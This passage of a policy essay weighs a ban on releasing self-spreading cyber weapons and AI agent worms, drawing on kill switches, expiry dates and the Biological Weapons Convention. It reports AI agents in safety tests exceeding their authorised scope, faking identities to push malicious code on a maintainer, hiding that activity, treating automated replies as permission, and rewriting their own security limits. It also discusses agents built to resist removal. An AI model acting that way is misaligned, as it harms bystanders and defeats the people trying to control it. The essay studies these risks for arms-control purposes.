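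A serious weakness of the idea is that a state can deter its rivals only by convincing them that the agent exists, which gives them a strong reason to search for it. Dubber and Lazar point out that revealing an exploit destroys its value. An agent hidden in a power company's network may not survive a thorough search, whereas a missile in a silo still works after the enemy has counted it. An AI agent that could keep finding new ways in would depend less on any one secret, but its owner would have to trust it, possibly for years, not to mistake an accident such as a broken cable for an act of war.

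### How worms compare with weapons that states have restrained

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, compares past attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. It finds that arms control is most likely to work when it is both desirable and feasible. States find it desirable when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value, for example because it harms people indiscriminately or upsets the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it in practice and check one another's compliance, and how many of them have to join.

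Whether states give up a weapon depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states that have them keep them because they can be decisive. Chemical weapons are useful too, since even the threat of gas forces the enemy to fight in masks. Most states gave them up because this advantage didn't outweigh the suffering they caused and the risk that an enemy would reply in kind. Worms seem closer in military value to gas than to nuclear weapons, but they cause much less horror. WannaCry and NotPetya did serious harm to companies and hospitals, but there were no photographs of their victims like those of soldiers injured by mustard gas.

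A complete ban has the advantage of clarity. Scharre and Lamberth find that states have kept to simple prohibitions, such as those on gas and blinding lasers, better than to rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early limits on submarines and on bombing cities failed in wartime, when states began attacking forbidden targets. A treaty that allowed worms to spread only inside a military network would be this weaker kind of rule. It would let armies keep tools like HermeticWizard, but each army would have to trust the others' judgement about where a network ended.

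The study also warns against technical detail in rules for weapons that are still developing, because states usually guess wrong about how the technology will change. In 1899 they banned projectiles filled with gas, and Germany later released gas from canisters. Rules about what a weapon is meant to do have lasted better. That favours a ban that covers programs set up to spread, rather than one that specifies a model size or a method of copying.

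A bigger difficulty is that many states would have to join, because open-weight models and ordinary computers are available almost everywhere. An agreement between the United States and China alone, as Fei proposes, would leave out Russia and North Korea, the two states usually blamed for the worst worms on record.

Scharre and Lamberth find that making an agreement legally binding has had little or no effect on whether states obeyed it, and that fear of an enemy's response has mattered far more. Germany used gas in the Second World War, but never against countries that could retaliate with gas. A ban on worms would therefore be weakest where one side depends heavily on computers and the other does not. Even so, a worm can harm the state that released it without any enemy response, which is true of few other weapons.

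### A payload that opens only on its target

Better aim would reduce several of these costs at once. Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky discovered in 2012, mostly on computers in Lebanon, shows how far ordinary code can go. Part of Gauss was encrypted, and the program did not contain the key. On each computer it worked through these steps:

1. It combined the names of folders on the computer with a fixed piece of data.
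2. It put the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can practically turn back into the text, and repeated this 10,000 times.
3. It compared the final number with one stored in the program. If they matched, it used the same names to compute the key and open the payload.

The payload stayed encrypted on any other computer. Analysts had been able to read a description of Stuxnet's target in its code, but this code held only the hash. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of names, failed to decrypt the payload, and asked the public for help. Nobody has publicly reported decrypting it.

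This kind of lock keeps the payload from harming bystanders and keeps analysts from learning the attacker's secrets. It would also make a norm about payloads harder to enforce, because outsiders could see that the program checked for a target but not which target it selected or what damage the payload would do. They could still read any code that made the program spread.

However, the lock does not limit spreading. Kaspersky saw no worm features in Gauss, but a worm with the same lock could still infect a hundred thousand computers before reaching its target. Its makers would also have to know the target computer's folder names in advance.

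An AI agent might need much less advance knowledge than Stuxnet did. Its operator could tell it to find the computers that program a certain plant's controllers. Unlike Stuxnet, the agent could read file names, invoices and email on each machine it reached, and copy itself only to machines that seemed to lead to those computers.

Recent tests suggest that agents are becoming good enough at this kind of investigation. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models the same goal in a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful agents designed experiments to test their hypotheses about unfamiliar services and built their own tools.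 However, a misconfigured router let them skip a step, and no human defenders were watching.

Suppose that a spreading agent examines 100,000 computers, of which 50 really lead to its target. It recognises 45 of them and wrongly accepts 1% of the others:

0.01 × 99,950 ≈ 1,000

The agent would copy itself to about 1,045 machines, and about 96% of those copies would be mistakes, because the right machines are so rare that even a fairly accurate agent often picks wrong ones. But 1,000 stray copies would be far fewer than Stuxnet's 100,000, and defenders would be less likely to notice them. The attacker would run less risk of blowback and could keep using its exploits for longer. On this reasoning, making spreading agents better at telling targets from other machines would make them more attractive to a careful state.

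The same skill could also make worms less necessary. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168 and took about 15 hours. At that price, an attacker could try to break into a thousand chosen networks for $168,000, using a separate agent for each instead of a program that copies itself from one victim to another. Attacking real networks would cost more, but states have used worms partly because they had too few skilled people to attack many places at once, and agents could ease that shortage. This changes little for isolated networks, because the agent still has to get in on its own.

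### Agents that ignored their limits

Discrimination requires an agent to recognise the right target and to leave other systems alone, even when attacking them would help it succeed. Stuxnet's payload checked equipment types and motor frequencies, and it never launched its main attack on a controller that failed the check. An AI agent's restraint is less reliable because it depends on how the model responds to its instructions, possibly in a situation nobody has tested.

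AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test the institute ran in July to compare two simulated networks. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. The agents could download tools from the open internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

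In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting harm.

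AISI then tested this behaviour in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, again with its cyber filters off, completed an out-of-scope attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

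These figures do not measure how an agent would behave in military use. The models may have detected that the September test was a simulation and acted differently. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI notes that the July instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. None of the reported actions involved an agent spreading copies of itself.

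By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra keeps within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The two organisations set up their tests differently, so both sets of results may be correct. This should worry a commander, because an agent that stays within its limits throughout one set of trials could still break them in the next.

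Hard tasks may be the most dangerous ones to give an agent. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although it also saw rule-breaking in runs where the agent had what it needed. States would be most tempted to use a spreading agent against a target they could not reach in any other way, and attacking such a target is a nearly impossible task.

A state could train its own model to be more obedient, or combine an agent with fixed checks. For example, it could encrypt the payload, as Gauss's makers did, so that the agent could not decrypt it on the wrong machine. Fixed checks on the agent's movement would be harder to write, because a state would use an agent when it does not know the route in advance.

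### Agents that resist removal

Dubber and Lazar are more worried about what happens after people lose control of a weapon. A robot weapon that goes wrong eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. A software agent could copy itself to other networks, split its model into parts that run on separate machines, and keep several copies of each part. If defenders removed some of the machines, the rest could replace what was missing. Defenders could not be sure the agent was gone until they had found every part.

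They concede that a model spread over distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem in a few years. The slow output of the linked television boxes in Anthropic's tests shows how much engineering remains. They answer the objection that defenders would see the copying by citing several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody detected in time. They also expect a careful agent to install its full model only on suitable machines, as the Toronto worm was designed to do. The parts of this design exist separately, but nobody has publicly shown an agent that repairs itself in this way across networks it has broken into.

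Most governments have a reason not to release a self-propagating agent, because they could not remove it any more easily than anyone else could. A government that wanted a dead hand would see the difficulty of removing it as an advantage.

Dubber and Lazar nevertheless advise against relying on a ban. Offensive cyber tools are cheap and deniable and give small states unusual leverage, and a state cannot prove which tools it has without revealing its exploits. Leaked code also spreads in a way that nuclear material does not. They expect the states and criminals most willing to take risks would ignore a ban, while defenders might relax because of it. They prefer limiting the spread of such tools and spending more on defence and on manual backups for power and water systems.

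Dubber and Lazar are right that a ban would not stop a determined criminal. But the argument about secrecy applies mainly to bans on developing or owning an agent, not to a ban on releasing one. They give no example of defenders relaxing because of a treaty. A government could sign one and still pay for manual controls at its water plants.

### What would change a government's mind

A government deciding whether to release a spreading agent has to compare it with the next best way of reaching the same target. Put crudely, release pays if

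g × V > q × C + E

Here *V* is the value of reaching the target, and *g* is the amount by which spreading raises the chance of reaching it. *q* is the chance that the agent escapes control, *C* is the loss if it does, and *E* is the value of the exploits and secrecy that the attacker expects to lose.

| Situation (invented numbers) | g × V | q × C + E | Does release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's worm | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.5 × 100 + 10 = 60 | No |
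| Agent with much better discrimination | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.1 × 100 + 10 = 20 | Yes |
| The same agent, but cheap targeted attacks do nearly as well | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.1 × 100 + 10 = 20 | No |

AI could therefore make releasing a spreading weapon more or less tempting. Agents that target accurately reduce *q*, and models that write new exploits quickly reduce *E*, both of which make release more tempting. Cheap agents built for single, chosen targets reduce *g*, which makes release less tempting. The hardest case for a ban is an attack on an isolated weapons plant in wartime, because *V* and *g* are both high.

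*C* is the term governments can influence most directly. More than seven months passed between NotPetya and the joint condemnation of Russia. An agreed response within weeks would raise *C*. So would a rule that any unauthorised spreading breaks the ban, because the sender could no longer argue that it had designed its payload carefully. *C* would also rise if a state believed that releasing one agent would free its rivals to release theirs.

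Blowback and sanctions would deter some countries less than others. North Korea has little to fear from blowback or further sanctions, but it depends on China for most of its trade. China could do far more than a general treaty to deter North Korea from releasing a worm, and it has a reason to, because the worm could infect Chinese networks.

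## Mandatory kill switches, expiry dates and geographic limits

A state that refuses to give up self-propagating agents might still agree to release them only with built-in limits. Such a rule makes sense only if careful engineering can confine a cyber weapon to its target, as Bellovin, Landau and Lin (2017) argue it can in *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons*.

### What aiming requires

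Bellovin and colleagues require that the attacker be able to direct the weapon at designated targets, and that an attack on those targets do as little significant harm as possible to anyone else.

Both conditions depend on intelligence about the target. To meet the first, the attacker needs details that single out the target, ideally the serial numbers of its parts, and the weapon has to compare them with what it finds on each machine. To meet the second, the attacker has to know who else relies on the target. A foreign ministry's mail server, for example, might also handle the health ministry's mail, so an attack confined to that server would still disrupt both ministries. Damaging a system can cause more trouble than destroying it, because connected systems may detect a lost connection but go on using corrupted data.

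A further requirement for worms is that the spreading itself must not cause major disruption. Bellovin and colleagues think the Morris worm would have failed this test and Stuxnet would have passed easily.

Their main evidence is that the attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008, the Natanz plant and the film company Sony did no significant damage beyond their targets. But the attackers in Estonia and Georgia flooded websites and network links with traffic, without using a worm that spread between victims. At Sony, people spent months exploring the network before a worm wiped the disks. Only Stuxnet, the worm used against Natanz, had to spread from one organisation to another without human direction, and it spread beyond its intended target. The four cases are therefore weak evidence that attackers can contain a worm, although they do show that attackers can restrict a payload to chosen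 targets.

Shamoon, a program that wiped disks at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, is a better example of containment. It copied itself through shared network drives, so it stayed inside the company.

In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, Aitel (2016) objected that a draft of the Bellovin paper classed both spying tools and destructive tools as cyber weapons. The published version defines a cyber weapon by the damage it can do, which partly meets the objection. Researchers at ESET are more pessimistic about the engineering, concluding from their work on malicious code that its effects are hard to predict accurately and that its users can easily lose control of it.

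### Kill switches

Malware authors have built limits into their programs for decades. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveys examples going back to 1982. It distinguishes active controls, in which someone outside sends the program a command, from passive ones, in which the program acts on what it finds on the machine.

A remote kill switch is an active control, so every copy must be able to receive the stop order and verify that it came from the right sender. Verification is the easier part. The sender keeps a secret key and puts a matching public key in the program, which accepts only orders signed with the secret key. Analysts who take the program apart can find the public key but can't use it to forge an order. WannaCry had no such check, so someone other than its creators could stop it.

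A stop order is hard to deliver to every copy. The operators of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, could send infected machines a module that deleted the program, but only if those machines could contact the control servers. An order cannot reach a copy on an isolated network. Defenders also tend to block a worm's servers as soon as they find them, as Iran apparently did with Stuxnet's, which blocks the stop order too.

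The sender could instead design the worm so that each copy runs only while it keeps receiving fresh, signed permission. Blocking the servers that send the permission would then stop the worm. But this design would be useless against isolated networks, and reaching those is the best reason for a state to want a worm. Any defender could also defeat it by disconnecting their network.

Even a stop order that reaches most copies may not end an outbreak. Suppose that a worm doubling every four hours has infected 4,000 machines, and the order stops 90% of the copies. The other 400 need about 3.3 doublings to make up the loss:

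3.3 × 4 hours ≈ 13 hours

For a kill switch to work, the shutdown order has to reach nearly every copy of the worm, or owners have to close the openings it used in the meantime.

### Secret and public switches

A secret kill switch mainly serves its owner, who can end the operation when it becomes embarrassing or has achieved its aim. Everyone else has to wait for the owner to act. A public switch lets defenders protect themselves at once, but it also protects the target. The Code Red worm would not infect a server that had a file called "notworm" on its main drive. Anyone who knew this could protect a server by creating the file, whether the server belonged to a hospital or an army.

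Bellovin and colleagues consider a switch that would protect only certain places. Hospitals could put an agreed tag on their computers, or governments could publish a list of hospitals' network addresses, and weapons would avoid the tagged computers and the listed addresses. But an army could tag its own computers, and the addresses change when administrators replace equipment. Checking for the tag might also reveal the weapon.

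As another compromise, a state could publish a worm's stop order once the worm has served its purpose. Bellovin and colleagues suggest a similar step for the flaws a weapon used, which an attacker could disclose afterwards so that possible victims can patch them. The state could publish the order anonymously, because the order's signature would show that it was genuine. It would have to accept that the order would stop the worm everywhere, including at the target, and bystanders would have no protection during the operation.

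### Expiry dates

An expiry date needs no outside signal, so it can work on an isolated network. But it depends on the infected machine's clock, which may be wrong. Some cheap devices lose the time when the power fails and restart with a date years in the past. If such a device cannot reach a time server, the worm on it may keep running long after the expiry date.

The sender also has to set a single expiry date at launch. If each copy ran for 48 hours from its own installation, every new copy would start another 48 hours, and the worm might never die out.

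Suppose that a state releases a worm onto one machine with an expiry date 48 hours away, and the number of infected machines doubles every four hours. The worm has time for 12 doublings:

2^(48/4) = 2^12 = 4,096 machines

The result depends heavily on the speed.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 48 hours | Infected machines at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours (rough figure for the Toronto worm) | 1.6 | 3 |
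| 6 hours | 8 | 256 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 4,096 |
| 2 hours | 24 | 16.8 million |
| 1.2 hours (WannaCry) | 40 | Every vulnerable machine within reach |

If the worm spreads twice as fast as its makers expected, the number of infected machines is squared, from 4,096 to 16.8 million. A real outbreak would run out of vulnerable machines sooner, but the example shows how little room there is for error in estimating the rate of spread, which Morris misjudged with his own worm.

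Earlier worms with expiry dates were set to run for much longer than 48 hours. Welchia's expiry date was more than four months after its release. MyDoom, an email worm, was programmed to stop spreading on 12 February 2004, less than three weeks after it appeared, but by then it had already spread around the world.

### Geographic limits and caps on copies

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *The Principle of Distinction* (2023) describes geofencing as limiting malware to a certain range of internet addresses. But an address identifies a network connection and is only loosely tied to a place. A multinational company may route the traffic of several national offices through one country, so all their computers appear to be there. Many machines in an office also share one public address and use private addresses among themselves, and offices all over the world use the same private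 addresses. Raymond and colleagues note that this sharing makes address checks less reliable, although a program could look for further clues in nearby routers. A laptop can also pass the check in one country and carry the worm to another the next day.

The first version of Conficker did not infect a computer if its keyboard was set to Ukrainian or its IP address was in Ukraine. Its makers were Ukrainian and presumably wanted to avoid trouble with their own police. The worm still infected millions of machines elsewhere. A treaty that only required a geofence would therefore achieve little, because the geofence might protect only the sender's country. The treaty would have to require that the worm run only in a named place.

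A cap on copies seems simpler, but a cap for each copy is very different from a cap on the total. Melissa, an email worm from 1999, sent itself to no more than 50 addresses from each victim's address book. If every recipient had opened the message, the first victim would have led to 50 more, then 2,500, then 125,000. Stuxnet's limit of three computers per USB drive had the same weakness. (Raymond and colleagues write that this limit did not function, whereas Symantec's analysis of the code confirmed it. It could not have contained the worm in either case.)

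Enforcing a limit on the total number of copies normally requires a shared counter that every copy can reach. A sender could avoid this by giving the first copy an allowance, say 1,000. Whenever a copy infects another machine, it gives the new copy half of its allowance, and a copy with an allowance of one cannot spread. There can then never be more than 1,000 copies, even if they never communicate.

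A copying allowance is probably the most dependable limit for an isolated network, but the worm might run out before it found its target. Much of the allowance would end up on machines from which the worm couldn't spread further. The limit can fail if an owner duplicates an infected machine from a backup, because this duplicates the allowance too.

### Checking the limits from outside

Before an attack, a state could prove that its worm had these features only by showing someone the code. Inspectors would see the exploits and perhaps the target. Raymond and colleagues point out that the limits themselves can reveal an attacker's intentions. If Iran had analysed Stuxnet before any centrifuge broke, it could have learned what to defend from the worm's checks on equipment. Very specific limits may also help identify who made the program. Few states would accept such an inspection, and those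 that did could change the code afterwards.

After an attack, analysts can examine a captured copy for an expiry date or a cap. They can establish that the program accepts a signed stop order, but not that the sender still has the key or is willing to use it. Stuxnet's operators could most likely have removed it from many computers outside the target but did not. A captured copy also shows only what that version contained.

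A containment rule and a ban on release would both rely largely on evidence gathered after a worm had escaped. But a containment rule would also require analysts to judge whether the worm's limits were adequate, and a sender could encrypt parts of the program to make that difficult.

### Limits that an agent can rewrite

All of these features depend on each copy continuing to run the code its makers wrote. Without being told to, the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code to bypass local security controls, so Guan and colleagues relied on barriers outside the virtual machines, such as a block on outgoing traffic.

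A state that releases a worm has no such outer layer. The agent carries its limits with it to machines where it may have full administrator rights. It would not necessarily delete its expiry date, since the rewriting was occasional and a model trained to respect its limits might leave them alone. But an agent built to repair whatever blocks its progress could treat an expiry check as another fault to fix.

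Encryption helps only if it withholds something the agent needs. An agent cannot forge a signed permission to continue, but it might remove the line of code that checks for one. A payload it cannot decrypt is harder to work around.

The language model would be the most useful thing to withhold. An operator that keeps the model on its own server can stop the copies from planning new attacks by shutting the server down. For an AI worm, this could be a much better kill switch than a stop order, because it would work even if the copies did not follow orders. But investigators might trace the server, the worm could not work on an isolated network, and an agent might install an open-weight model as a replacement. The Toronto worm's design has no such central server, and Guan and colleagues write that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines.

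### Containment rules or a ban

States would probably accept containment rules more readily than a ban because they have their own reasons to want predictable weapons. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, notes that the ability to tailor effects gives military planners confidence in the result and helps them avoid collateral damage. The ICRC already lists geofencing, kill switches and testing in realistic conditions among the precautions attackers should take in war. Its online casebook includes a firmer recommendation that those who conduct cyber operations in a conflict "must" adopt technical measures to limit the impact on civilians.

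These rules would help keep careful states from being occasionally careless. They would do less to restrain those who release an agent without caring where the damage falls, and Raymond and colleagues concede that their framework is of little use to such people. A ban would also do little to stop anyone determined to ignore it, but it would make clear that releasing the agent was wrong.

One objection to containment rules is that they make releasing a worm legitimate. A government could cite its kill switch as proof of responsible conduct, and other states would have to argue about whether the switch was good enough. Supporters can reply that no ban exists and that the laws of war already allow some worms, so the rules would only add restrictions. That reply is fair for wartime, but in peacetime a treaty listing the conditions for releasing a worm might well become the first explicit permission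 to release one.

In its guidance, the ICRC gives malware that spreads by itself through an open network, using a flaw common to civilian and military systems, as an example of an indiscriminate weapon. It does not treat containment features as permission to use such malware. SecurityWeek reports that the ICRC's rules for civilian hackers in wartime prohibit using tools that spread automatically and may damage military and civilian objects alike.

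The case for containment is strongest for a worm that stays inside one organisation, as Shamoon did and HermeticWizard apparently did. The attacker can limit how such a worm spreads without relying on a remote signal or a guess about geography. But the attacker must still know where the organisation's network ends, and Maersk's network reached around the world.

These limits conflict with the purpose of a worm that has to cross from one organisation to another. Stuxnet's makers could not know how long the worm would take to reach the right controller, or how many computers it would pass through. A 48-hour expiry or a cap of 1,000 copies might well have made the operation fail. The looser limits they chose let the worm reach more than 155 countries. Negotiators would have to set numerical limits, and limits strict enough to protect bystanders would often amount to a ban.

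A treaty could instead ban release but let other states take working limits into account when they respond to a violation. A state that broke the ban would then still have a reason to contain the damage. But a government might count on a mild response and release a worm it would otherwise have held back.

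## The Biological Weapons Convention as a model

States have already banned one kind of weapon that can spread by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 member states and describes the treaty as the first multilateral ban on a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale, so both supporters and opponents of an unverified ban on worms can cite it.

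### What Article I forbids

Under Article I, members promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes, other biological agents or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The promise also covers weapons and other equipment built to deliver these agents or toxins in war or for any other hostile purpose.

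The Biological Weapons Convention bans more than self-replicating agents, so it matches a ban on worms less closely than some descriptions of it suggest. It covers contagious diseases such as smallpox, but also toxins, which are poisons that living things produce or that chemists synthesise. Tuzmukhamedov notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a legal introduction for the UN, that toxins cannot reproduce and affect only those exposed to them. The Convention also covers anthrax, which multiplies inside its victims but hardly ever passes from one person to another.

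Article I permits holding a material only for a peaceful reason, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that everything relevant to the Convention is forbidden unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and quantities. A laboratory may keep enough anthrax to test a vaccine, but it has no peaceful use for a tonne. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* states that no purely scientific definition of the forbidden items is possible, because the same material can serve peaceful and hostile ends. The criterion also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet.

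A cyber treaty could borrow this criterion, and it would then cover worms that spread by methods nobody has thought of yet. But the number of copies would not matter, because a single stored copy of a worm can make the rest and is therefore as dangerous as a million. Finding a tonne of anthrax would give inspectors strong evidence of a weapons programme, but if they found a worm on a university's computer, they would have to rely almost entirely on judging the owner's purpose.

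The Convention also differs from a ban on release in the acts it restricts. Article I does not mention use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already forbidden the use of biological weapons in war, but it let states build and store them, and many states reserved the right to reply in kind. Tuzmukhamedov takes the words "never in any circumstances" in Article I to rule out that exception. Several of the Convention's five-yearly review conferences have affirmed that using the weapons violates it.

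| Act | Geneva Protocol (1925) | Convention (1972) | Ban on releasing worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing or keeping the weapon | Allowed | Forbidden without a peaceful purpose | Allowed |
| Using it in war | Forbidden | Forbidden, by interpretation | Forbidden |
| Using it in peacetime | Not covered | Forbidden, by interpretation | Forbidden |
| Using it in retaliation | Allowed to states that reserved the right | Forbidden | Forbidden |

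A ban on release therefore resembles the Protocol more than the Convention, in that it lets states keep what they may not release. The Protocol's record is mixed. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, spread plague and other diseases in China before and during the Second World War.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A six-month review across the government had concluded that they offered no compelling military advantage. The country also had nuclear and chemical weapons, and Nixon promised only that it would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals. In February 1970, after members of Congress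 noted that he had omitted toxins, he renounced those too.

The fear of losing control of a biological weapon applies almost equally to worms. A government that releases a contagious disease cannot be sure that it will stay abroad, and NotPetya, which the US and UK governments attributed to the Russian military, also harmed companies in Russia. But programmers can restrict what a worm does once it reaches a computer, as Stuxnet's makers did, while weapons developers in 1969 could not make a disease harm only soldiers.

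Doubts about the military value of biological weapons apply less to worms. Germs take days to make people ill, and wind and sunlight can ruin an attack, so commanders found it hard to plan operations that relied on germs. A worm can act within minutes of arriving, and it may be the only weapon that can reach an isolated plant like Natanz.

A state with skilled hackers and missiles can give up worms and still reach most of its targets, much as the United States could rely on nuclear weapons after giving up biological ones. A poorer state might see a ban as rich countries offering to give up something they do not need.

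Historians still disagree about Nixon's motives. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. According to the article, Nixon plausibly sent a misleading message about the weapons' usefulness to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb". The article adds that the United States was then under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

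If that account is right, the United States gave up an effective weapon because it would have lost more if everybody had one. A country that depends heavily on computers could reason the same way about worms, even if it thought they worked. But the argument does not persuade rivals who hope to gain from a cheap weapon, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological programme soon afterwards.

Nixon renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty banning them. Negotiators had long discussed chemical and biological weapons together, which Tuzmukhamedov calls a stumbling block. In 1971 they agreed to deal with biological weapons first, and that August the United States and the Soviet Union, with six of its allies, introduced identical drafts on the same day. A treaty on chemical weapons, with inspectors, did not follow until 1993. This history supports negotiating about worms separately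 from other cyber weapons, because states can agree to give up the weapon they value least before they settle what to do about the rest.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance, unlike other treaties of the period such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members promise to consult one another about problems, and a member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. The Council may investigate, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support, and the Council did not approve an investigation.

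The Soviet government was one of the three that kept the official copies of the Convention. In the early 1970s it began greatly expanding its secret biological weapons programme, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Western governments had suspicions, but they did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

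They had seen one sign of it ten years earlier. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980, but the Soviet government held the medical records and controlled access to the city. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat explanation plausible.

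In May 1992, after 13 years of official denial, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. He had been the region's Communist Party chief when it happened. Meselson and his colleagues were able to visit that year and settle the question by interviewing families and examining wind records. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and that animals had died farther along the same line. The pattern fitted a single release on one day.

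To strengthen the convention, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the commitment was political rather than legal, and many states did not send reports. In the 1990s members began to negotiate a binding protocol on verification. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose companies' secrets and defence work.

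No formal negotiation on verification followed for two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group with seven topics, including compliance, scientific advances and help for countries under attack. It was meant to finish in December 2025 but could not adopt a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that diplomats had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text by the end of the group's August 2026 session. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without a deal.

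As of late November 2026, the working group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Every member has to accept the report, and the paragraphs already settled do not bind anyone until the whole text is agreed. An agreed report would not bring inspections, because members agree on verification only that next year's review conference should set up another working group. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the new group's mandate should mention "legally-binding" measures, a phrase the United States questioned.

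Trade has divided members at least as much as verification has. Article X encourages them to exchange biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some states want easier access to these materials and knowledge, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons. A treaty limiting AI capabilities would probably lead to the same dispute over chips and models. A ban on releasing worms would mostly avoid it, because there is no legitimate trade in infecting other people's computers.

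### The 2017 proposal for a cyber equivalent

In May 2017, a few days after WannaCry began to spread, Patrick Cirenza proposed a cyber version of the Convention in The Diplomat. He argued that cyber weapons, like diseases, can spread beyond control and do far more damage than their users intend. He described WannaCry as a warning that did relatively little harm, since someone who wanted to kill people could have used a more destructive program.

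Cirenza thought that existing norms already restrained states. He wrote that states had held back their most destructive cyber weapons in Iraq in 2003, Georgia in 2008, Libya in 2011 and the campaign against Islamic State in 2016. He accepted that they also had other motives, such as keeping capabilities secret, but he considered unintended damage, especially to hospitals, the overriding worry in almost every case. Criminals and other non-state groups did not share this worry, and they could now obtain weapons that governments had built.

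This diagnosis supports a ban on stockpiles better than a ban on release. WannaCry used an exploit that the National Security Agency had kept and somebody had stolen. A ban on release alone would leave such collections in place, where they could still be stolen. Cirenza also presumed that WannaCry's attackers were not a state, but most later accounts blame North Korea, which makes the distinction between restrained governments and reckless outsiders less convincing.

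Cirenza's article proposes no wording for the treaty, and the wording would be difficult to write. A government could say that it kept an exploit to test its own networks or to spy, and the Convention's categories do not clearly classify spying as peaceful or hostile. He calls the Convention "remarkably successful" without mentioning the Soviet programme. A government could hide an exploit in far less space than Biopreparat needed.

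### Contagion, revulsion and speed

The comparison between worms and biological weapons works best for what happens after release. Worms and contagious diseases both spread by making copies and can reach people the sender never meant to harm. A small mistake at the start can affect other countries before anyone understands what has happened. Governments can see why they might want to forbid the release of such a weapon without agreeing on how it works.

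People may find it harder to care as much about banning self-propagating AI agents as they did about banning biological weapons. Long before the 1972 Convention, people thought of poison and deliberate disease as especially shameful ways to fight. When Nixon asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, he spoke of weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Malware mostly destroys data and money, and many people admire the skill of those who write it. Attitudes might change quickly if a worm killed patients in large numbers, but a treaty should not depend on this.

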